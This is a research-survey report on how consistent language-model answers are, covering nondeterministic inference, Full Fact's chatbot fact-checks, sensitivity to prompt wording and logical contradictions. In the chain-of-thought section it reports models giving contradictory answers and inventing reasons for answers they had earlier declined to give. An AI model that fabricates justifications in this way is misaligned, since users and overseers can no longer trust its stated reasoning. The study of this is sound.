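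*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* found that one component used to run a compressed version of Qwen 3 8B gave different results on repeated runs, even under fixed conditions. Major updates to the underlying software libraries also changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so a service could start giving different replies after an upgrade even if its load and model stayed the same.

### How much the arithmetic matters

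Thinking Machines sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge, according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server handling about six requests per second. The two versions of each 512-token reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But most pairs that differed once soon differed again, with few or no matching tokens in between.

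Counting matching tokens exaggerates how much the content changed, because one extra word can shift the position of every later token. The 80 replies in the Thinking Machines experiment likewise differed in wording, but not necessarily in content.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, counted changed answers instead, using the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Even though the model always took the highest-scoring token, changing only the load on the server changed the answer to 33 problems, or 2.5%. That is far less variation than in the table above, where two people asking at temperature 1 get different answers 39% of the time, but it is a problem for someone comparing two models whose scores differ by a point or two.

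### The cost of identical replies

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting some of the kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplication on the chip. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 replies were identical.

The fix made the model slower. A job that took 26 seconds on vLLM, an open-source program for running models, took 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. Thinking Machines then improved one of the kernels and cut the time to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than without the fix.

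Other developers adopted the method within two weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running models, added a deterministic mode. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of 34% with two of the three versions tested.

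SGLang also lets developers attach a random seed to each request, so that repeating a request with the same seed gives the same reply even above temperature 0. A seed alone isn't enough, because the scores can still change with the batch size.

vLLM has a similar mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, whoever runs the server turns it on with a setting, and it works on certain chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. A person using a chatbot through a website can't turn it on.

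Later measurements found larger slowdowns in some conditions. Gond and colleagues had a server handle 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable reply. Because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. These figures come from different models and workloads, so they don't show that the method got slower over time.

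Newer approaches take less computation. Gond and colleagues generate tokens the fast way, then recompute them in groups of a fixed size and release only those that match. If a token doesn't match, the system resumes from the last one that did. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need a repeatable reply can skip the check.

Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels but fix the choice between them before the server starts, so the batch can't influence it. This takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. An operator has to tune the choices for the expected traffic, since running with settings tuned for another kind can take more than four times as long.

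*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that DeepSeek built with batch-invariant kernels from the start, and reports that they add negligible overhead when generating text. But DeepSeek's aim was to keep results identical between training and use, not to give chatbot users the same answer twice. Reproducible training is also a major reason for the wider interest in these kernels. Xin and colleagues describe a training run that collapsed with ordinary kernels and stayed stable with theirs.

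Most chatbots probably don't give repeatable replies now. LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results, and in January 2026 Gond and colleagues wrote that such modes were still largely confined to debugging and verification. Even in a deterministic mode, a chatbot's replies will vary if it samples at a temperature above 0 without a fixed seed.

### Search, memory and user profiles

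Researchers who measure repeatability usually send the model an identical input each time. In a consumer product, the model may receive different inputs even when the user types the same words, because the software around the model can add other material. A chatbot with memory, for instance, can add details saved from earlier conversations, so someone who once mentioned being vegetarian may get different restaurant suggestions from those a neighbour gets for the same question. The provider may also have switched to another model without saying so.

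When a model searches the web before answering, its input changes as the web changes. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims shortly before it published articles on those claims, and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors.

Some answers improved after the articles appeared. Most of the models had identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all of those later gave correct answers. For a fake picture of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model corrected their answers using Full Fact's article, but two other Gemini models repeated the error.

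A later answer can correct one error and introduce another. Grok falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected this but claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

Comparing one answer from before publication with one from after can't fully separate the effect of new information from chance. Search probably explains the change where a model cited Full Fact's article, but Grok's new error about Mamdani could have come from either a search result or chance.

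OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's use of their APIs, the connections through which developers' software sends requests to the models. OpenAI said this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact replied that it can't tell which version people are using in an app or online. The objections are reasonable, but they also mean that someone can get one answer from a company's app and another from software built on its models.

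### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different facts to different people. They sent 19 models the same requests with 100 different personas, fictional people whose characteristics follow US census data. Each message began "Here's a bit about me", gave the persona's age, sex, background and work, and then asked for five facts, with sources, about one of 15 topics. They sent 28,500 requests in all.

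To compare the replies, software converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. 100 personas give 4,950 pairs of replies per topic, and a model's score is the average over all pairs and topics.

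Consistency scores ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.91 for Grok-3 and averaged 0.87. Newer models weren't reliably more consistent. Grok-3 scored higher than Grok-4, and the small Claude 3.5 Haiku scored higher than Claude Opus 4.1. The most consistent topic was the leaders of the G7 countries (0.90), and the least consistent was the job market (0.79).

Banyas and colleagues give an example from Gemma-3-4B, the least consistent model on the topic of the job market. One persona got the answer that older workers' participation in the labour force was "rising steadily", while another got the answer that it had fallen significantly during the pandemic and had since been recovering.

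The study can't show how much of the variation came from the personas. Banyas and colleagues left the temperature at its default, so random sampling would have produced different replies even if all 100 messages had been identical. They didn't measure that variation by sending the same message repeatedly, with or without a persona. If 100 identical messages had also produced a score of 0.87, the personas would have made no difference. Different default temperatures may also explain some of the gaps between models.

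Two replies can also differ without contradicting each other. So many statements about the job market are true that two replies can each include five without overlapping. There are fewer obvious things to say about who leads the G7 countries. This could explain much of the gap in consistency between the two topics, whereas Banyas and colleagues attribute low consistency mainly to recent events and controversy.

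Missing replies also affected the results. On the first pass, 1,111 requests got no valid response, and 78.7% of these were about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. DeepSeek-Chat-V3 failed to respond to 83 of the 100 personas on that topic. Banyas and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained or configured models to avoid controversial subjects, but say this needs further study.

They retried the failed requests and say they excluded those that never succeeded. Yet DeepSeek-Chat-V3's results on the conflict include 13 error messages, and none of its compared pairs are missing, so the software probably scored the errors as replies. It would then have compared an error with a real reply in 1,131 of the 4,950 pairs, or 23%. This alone could explain most of the drop from the model's average of 0.87 to its score of 0.68 on this topic.

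### Full Fact's daily questions

After its trial, Full Fact began a benchmark that asks leading models the same questions every day. It published the first results in October 2026, after ten weeks, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The benchmark covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

Full Fact's staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. There were five criteria:

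- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and acknowledges uncertainty.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current.
- Consistency: whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when someone asks in a different way.
- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

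Full Fact's "consistency" therefore combines repeatability with robustness to rewording.

Full Fact found that the models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But in a handful of cases the models were clearly inconsistent, and in one of these a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. A user who asks on only one day has no way of knowing that the next day's answer will be different.

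Several models also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied across England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and left out the caveats that an accurate answer needed. For example, patients in England usually pay prescription charges and patients in Wales don't, so a single answer for the whole UK will mislead someone. Making the models' answers more repeatable wouldn't fix this omission.

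Some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. The models also differed in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots fail in everyday use, and they weren't a random sample of what people ask. Collecting answers daily for ten weeks can show how much the answers to a particular question vary, but it doesn't broaden the set of questions. If a model repeated misinformation on one in ten questions of a certain kind, a random set of 22 such questions would have about a 10% chance of missing the problem (0.9²²).

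### When variation is useful

People often want variation in creative work. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten café names, dislikes them all and asks again doesn't want the same ten. Gond and colleagues give this as a reason to check only the requests that need repeatable replies, such as those used for testing or auditing. Some training methods also depend on variety, because the model has to produce different answers so that developers can reward the better ones.

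Random sampling can also reveal uncertainty. If a model assigns 73% probability to "Yes" and 27% to "No", someone who asks ten times at temperature 1 will probably see both answers. At temperature 0, the same model outputs "Yes" almost every time, which hides the uncertainty. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to check an answer, but Ding found that agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

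Answers should also change when the facts do. A chatbot that gave the same reply before and after a change in the voter ID rules would be consistent but out of date. Full Fact's criteria for consistency and timeliness can therefore conflict unless scorers know when the facts changed. Asking each question several times on the same day would help to distinguish changes in the facts from variation in the chatbot. The facts probably won't change within an hour, so differences between answers given in that time are more likely to come from the chatbot.

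## How much does rewording a request change the result?

A chatbot that always gives the same reply to the same message can still give different answers when people word the same request differently. One guest might ask the hotel's chatbot "Are dogs allowed?" and another "Can I bring my dog?" Every word of a request affects the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If "Yes" and "No" have close scores, a new wording can change which one scores higher, and software that always picks the highest-scoring token will then give a different answer.

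Rewording a request usually changes a model's average score on ordinary questions by only a few points, but it often changes which questions the model gets right. It can have a much larger effect on how often the model meets exact requirements, such as a fixed number of words.

### Early findings

Some older models were sensitive even to punctuation. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and changed only its layout, such as capital letters, spacing and the marks between a label and the text after it. Accuracy differed between layouts by about 10 percentage points on average, and by up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the median difference was 6.4 points.

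No layout was best for every model, so the choice of layout could change which of two models scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points in a different layout.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, found similar reversals when they changed the words. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

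Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that a test with a single wording shows little about a model, and called for tests with many wordings. They also argued that the right way to summarize the results depends on who needs them. A developer who writes one prompt for one product can go by the model's best score, since the developer chooses the wording. A company whose model has to serve everyone needs to know how it performs across all the wordings.

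### IFEval++

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFEval++, which also tests models with several versions of each prompt. It extends an older test, IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. By 2025 the best models had almost solved IFEval, with GPT-5 scoring 95.9%.

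Dong and colleagues added nine "cousin prompts" to each original, three of each kind. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep, and its cousins show the differences:

- Rephrasing keeps the task and the requirement but changes the words. The cousin asks for a "blog-style article" on the best strategies, still with at least 400 words.
- Distractor addition keeps the original request and adds a compatible requirement, here plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original requirement.
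- Reconfiguration changes a detail of the requirement, here from at least 400 words to around 450. If the requirement has no adjustable detail, the task changes instead.

Only the first kind is strictly rewording. The other two test whether a model that can handle one request can also handle very similar ones.

The main score, reliable@k, is the share of cases in which a model passes all k prompts. With k = 1 and only the original prompts, this is ordinary accuracy. With k = 10, a model that gives nine good replies and one bad one fails the case.

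A single faulty prompt can therefore invalidate a whole case. If 1% of the added prompts were impossible to satisfy, nearly 9% of the cases would be impossible too (1 − 0.99⁹). To prevent this, Dong and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check each prompt against the code that would grade the replies. It caught all but three of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts in a trial.

They also corrected faults in IFEval. One prompt required the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas without using any commas. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the code accepted only replies with fewer than six.

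Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, and all of them scored much lower on reliable@10 than on the original prompts. GPT-5 did best, but its score still fell from 95.9% to 78.4%. The score of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%.

Rephrasing caused fewer failures than the other two kinds of change. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% for reconfigured prompts and 86.5% for distractors. The gap was wider for Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model, which scored 88.9% with rephrasings and about 80% with each of the other two.

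The ranking also changed. Among the 26 open models, Gemma-3-27B was 17th on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10. Its exact place on reliable@10 means little, because the models from second to seventh were within 1.8 points of each other, less than the margin of error for 541 cases. But several of those models had beaten it by six or seven points on the original prompts, and on reliable@10 they led it by at most 1.8.

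In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many cases that it had passed. The new limit was no harder to meet, since any reply of up to 600 words also satisfies it.

### How much of the drop comes from wording?

Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one even if the wording makes no difference, because a model has ten chances to fail. To separate this effect from the effect of rewording, Dong and colleagues also ran four models ten times on each original prompt and calculated pass^10, the share of prompts passed on all ten runs.

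| Model | Original prompts, one run | Original prompts, all ten runs | All ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Changing the prompts lowered the score by 12 to 18 points more than repeating them did. The split is approximate because the repeated runs used random sampling, while in the cousin-prompt test the software always chose the highest-scoring token. The third column therefore probably includes more random variation than the fourth.

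There is no such comparison for GPT-5, but its pass rates suggest that its failures are concentrated on certain requests. If it had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 65.8% of cases (0.959¹⁰). It passed all ten in 78.4%.

That calculation assumes the cousin prompts are as hard as the originals, and they may not be. If failures were independent, GPT-5 would have to pass 97.6% of the prompts on average to score 78.4%, so the cousins would have to be easier than the originals. This is unlikely, because added and altered requirements generally made the task harder.

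Results for separate types of requirement allow a better check. The decimals in these results indicate that the pass rates cover all ten prompts in each case, so they already reflect the cousins' difficulty. For GPT-5, four of the 25 types look like this:

| Requirement | Prompts passed | All ten passed, if failures were independent | All ten passed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include a title in special brackets | 99.5% | 95.1% | 97.3% |
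| Avoid certain words | 97.3% | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| Write the reply as JSON, a data format | 88.8% | 30.5% | 52.9% |
| Use only capital letters | 80.4% | 11.3% | 44.0% |

GPT-5's failures are strongly clustered for JSON and capital letters but scattered almost at random for forbidden words. Each row covers at most a few dozen cases, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. A developer can find clustered failures by testing and avoid those requests, but scattered failures are harder to plan for because success on one prompt gives little assurance about the next.

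Dong and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with capitals because they haven't learned which tokens contain lowercase letters. The grading could also be part of the problem, because the code for this requirement has to recognise the reply as English, and language-detection software may misjudge text written entirely in capitals.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies came from the scoring. A new wording can lead a model to phrase a correct answer differently, and a rigid scoring method then marks it wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve versions of the instructions for each, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model.

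On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, which compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. The standard deviation across the twelve versions was 28 percentage points under conventional scoring and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between versions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

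This objection weakens the early findings considerably, because Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked options by probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact text matching for many tasks. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also supports the objection. It found that models' scores in English and Spanish moved closer together when each answer option was scored by its most favourable paraphrase.

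Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. Suppose rewording 100 requests changes ten answers from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 19 answers have changed.

Hua and colleagues had people grade a model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all twelve versions of the prompt. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the result depended on the version, and this share was 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence that wording has minimal impact. That is true of the averages, but it's a generous description of a test in which more than a quarter of the questions had mixed results.

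In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points. On school mathematics problems, for instance, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and averaged 89.7% across all versions. But for some models, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across versions on more than 20% of questions.

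Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. People who checked about 1,250 pairs judged that 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing. The other 2% to 8% can't account for most of the changed results, but they make the exact rates uncertain.

The 2026 study *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* found the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions did not detectably change the systems' accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers. These changes matter more than average accuracy to a doctor considering a single patient.

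Some tests find no effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied choices such as whether to protect a watercolour or a spaniel wearing a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, four models showed no reliable shift in how often they put the living creature first. This result is also an average, so individual choices could still have changed in both directions.

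### Exact requirements and newer models

The objection about scoring is weaker when code checks a simple requirement. Hua and colleagues found that conventional scoring was as stable as the judge on a mathematics test whose software recognises equivalent expressions. A program that checks whether a reply has eight words doesn't need to recognise paraphrases, because it only counts words.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, used word counts to test newer models than those in IFEval++. They gave models 100 short tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three replies per wording. Only the sentence that stated the length changed. The table shows how often four of the models wrote exactly the right number of words, with the average for all nine models in this part of the study:

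| Wording | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 80.7% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 64.3% | 55.0% | 63.0% | 58.7% | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 35.7% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
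| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 83.0% | 42.0% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 33.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with the awkward fourth wording, but its score fell by more than half with the ordinary third wording. GPT-5.5 did almost as well with the third wording as with the first, but did poorly with the fourth. So no single wording rule, such as avoiding negative instructions, would work for both models.

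Chance can't explain differences this large. In three separate rounds with the first wording, Opus scored between 80.7% and 82.3%, and GPT-5.5 between 58.3% and 63.7%. Rigid counting doesn't explain them either. The program counts everything in the reply, so an opening such as "Here is" could push a good answer over the limit, but such openings appeared in fewer than 0.4% of the replies Zhan and colleagues checked for them.

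Ambiguity may explain some of the worst results. With "Use no word count except N", a phrasing few people would use, the average for eleven models fell from 49.2% to 18.7%, and Opus lost first place to Sonnet. When GPT-5.5 was asked for the chemical symbol for gold in five words, it wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au" under the plain wording and just "Au" under this one.

Models also did worse with wordings that people understood. All five people who read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" took it to mean exactly N words, but the models' average score was 12.2 points lower than with the plain wording.

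Rewording made less difference when the requirement was less exact. When six models could write anything from 8 to 12 words, they succeeded 89.4% of the time with a plain instruction and 80.6% with one that began with "avoid". GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning turned off in these tests, so the results probably understate how well it can count when it is able to check its work.

Checking replies with code can still be too strict. Zhan and colleagues also asked for replies in JSON and rejected any reply with extra text. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% under all three wordings, while GPT-4o mini rose from 7% to 55% when the instruction told it what to avoid. Nearly all the failures were replies that the software couldn't read as JSON, rather than replies with the wrong contents. Formatting marks around valid JSON would cause such failures, and removing them before checking might make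 the differences between wordings much smaller.

### Which remedies work?

Dong and colleagues tried three approaches to improving reliable@10. The first was to predict which prompts a model would fail, so that software could choose a safer wording in advance. Asking the model how confident it was did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B. Measuring how familiar the prompt's wording was to the model worked no better. A small classifier using the model's internal activations reached an AUC of 0.76 for both models, which is useful but would still miss many failures.

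Training worked better. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on several thousand other cousin prompts, each with a reply that had passed the check. Its reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to more than 45%, while training on a general set of instructions slightly lowered it. The training prompts came from the same 541 originals as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

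The third approach was to use more computation on each reply. More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies and software keeps one that passes the check, had the largest effect. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook the far larger Llama-3.3-70B. The gains levelled off at about twelve attempts.

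Rejection sampling works so well because a model fails reliable@10 if it fails any of the ten prompts, and a second or third attempt fixes most occasional failures. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of meeting the requirement on each attempt. With one attempt per prompt, it passes all ten prompts 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With three attempts, it has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once on a given prompt, and it passes all ten 92% of the time. Extra attempts don't help with a prompt that the model always fails, which is probably why the gains level off.

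The experiment also gave the method an ideal selector. The same code chose and graded the replies, so it never picked a bad reply when a good one was available. A real service would first have to work out the requirements from the person's message, and would also have to pay for every discarded reply.

A program can easily count the words in a summary of a rental contract, but it can't easily check whether the summary leaves out an important clause. The service would need another model as the selector for that, and models are much less dependable at detecting omissions. The selector in this experiment also didn't check quality, so a dull or inaccurate blog post with at least 400 words would have passed.

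Dong and colleagues found that a system prompt describing the assistant as highly skilled at following instructions didn't improve reliable@10. System prompts that told the model to adapt to a particular kind of person, such as a finance manager, lowered it by up to 8.2%. A developer who adds a persona to a chatbot should therefore retest the chatbot with several wordings of each request.

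## Do a model's answers contradict one another?

Two rewordings of a request have the same meaning and should get the same answer. Other requests differ in meaning, but the answer to one limits what the answer to the other can be. If the hotel's chatbot answers yes to "Are dogs allowed?" and yes to "Is the hotel dog-free?", one of the answers must be wrong, and a guest can tell this without knowing the hotel's policy. Researchers can therefore test for contradictions even when they have no answer key. Most of their tests use one of four rules:

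- Negation: a claim and its denial can't both be true. A model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog should reject the claim that it isn't one.
- Symmetry: two things can't each be larger than the other. "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?" and "Is the Danube longer than the Nile?" need opposite answers, unless the rivers are equally long.
- Transitivity: if Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, Anna is older than Carl.
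- Probability: the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A model that gives 70% for rain tomorrow and 50% for no rain has a total of 120%.

Some rules are much easier to satisfy by luck than others. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which introduces a set of logical tests called ProbCT, gives its negation test an "informativeness" of 1.0 and its transitivity test only 0.193. These figures match −log₂ of the share of possible answer combinations that each rule allows. A model that answered at random would pass the negation test half the time but the transitivity test seven times in eight, because only one of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no answers (yes, yes, no) breaks transitivity.

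The studies below put each question to the model separately, so they don't cover models that change an answer after the user objects.

### Negation and other logical changes

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four variants of each. One question states that rain always makes the ground wet and that it is raining now, then asks if the ground is wet. The variants change one thing at a time:

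- The contrapositive variant replaces the first statement with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which is logically equivalent.
- The double negation asks if it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- The negation asks if the ground is not wet, so the answer should change to no.
- The last variant changes only the grammar, as a control.

A model passes only if it gets all five questions right. Gu and Chen ran the test in April 2026:

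| Model | Original question right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Having five chances to fail explains little of GPT-5.4 mini's drop. If the variants were as easy as the originals and failures were independent, it would get all five right about 95% of the time (0.989⁵). It answered both the original and the control correctly in 98.7% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the original and the double negation, and 72.4% for the original and the contrapositive.

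More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with some questions and hurt it with others. On questions with several negations, the share of families it got entirely right rose from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", the share fell from 92% to 20%, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions and Gu and Chen counted all of those answers as wrong. Some of those answers may be defensible. In modern formal logic, "all the guests are vegetarians" is true even if there are no guests, so it doesn't imply that some guests are vegetarians.

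The negative questions are also awkward English. In conversation, someone who thinks the ground is wet would usually answer yes to "Is it not the case that the ground is wet?", but the answer key is based on a literal reading of "not", which makes the correct answer no. Gu and Chen checked the wording themselves but didn't test how other people understood it, so some of the failures may be misreadings of the questions.

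The form of a negation also affects a model's answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on sentences that used the word "not" and sentences with the same meaning that used a negative prefix. It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one. Misreading a "not" in a safety instruction could do far more harm than misreading one in a logic puzzle.

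### The same comparison asked both ways

In the largest of these studies of symmetry, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. The two questions in each pair made the same comparison in opposite directions. They put every question ten times to each of 15 chat and reasoning models and one base model, and asked for step-by-step reasoning before a yes or no.

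In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked if the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked if the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no again, this time reasoning that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.

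In 200 runs of each question, Gemini answered no to the first 99% of the time and no to the second 63% of the time. Someone who asked each question once would have about a 63% chance of getting contradictory answers.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or towards no across all questions of that type, and the less accurate answer erred in the direction of that lean. These conditions exclude many occasional contradictions, so the rates measure how often a model was systematically biased. A user would meet contradictions more often than that.

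GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. Newer models weren't always better. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for its predecessor.

Claude gave only two contradictory pairs of answers partly because it was cautious. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it declined to commit itself at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5% and the rate of contradictory pairs rose slightly. In some of the new contradictory pairs, the model made up reasons for an answer where it had previously declined to give one.

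The researchers estimate that only about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, which is too few to explain GPT-4o mini's result but could explain part of the lower rates. Chance also accounts for some of the flagged pairs. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

### Probabilities that don't add up

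Consistency checks are particularly useful for forecasts, since nobody can tell whether a forecast about 2028 is right until then. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied ten such checks to models' predictions about news events. They measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from it. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, someone who can bet at those odds could bet against both parties and make money whoever wins.

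If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is:

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is 0 when p + q = 1. Paleka and colleagues counted anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure, which is roughly the result for 50% and 60%. The forecast of 70% for rain and 50% for no rain gives 0.043. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed often:

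| Check | Rule | Failures, prediction-market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The consequence check has lower failure rates at least partly because it is easier to pass. It only requires one number not to exceed another, while the other checks require an exact relation. In the first two rows, rewording a question caused about as many failures as negating it, so most of the negation failures probably came from forecasts that shift whenever the model receives a new question, rather than from any difficulty with the word "not".

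More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Its correlation with overall inconsistency was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The conditional check had the strongest correlations, from 0.69 to 0.92, while those for the negation check ranged from −0.36 to 0.67. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

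### The reversal curse

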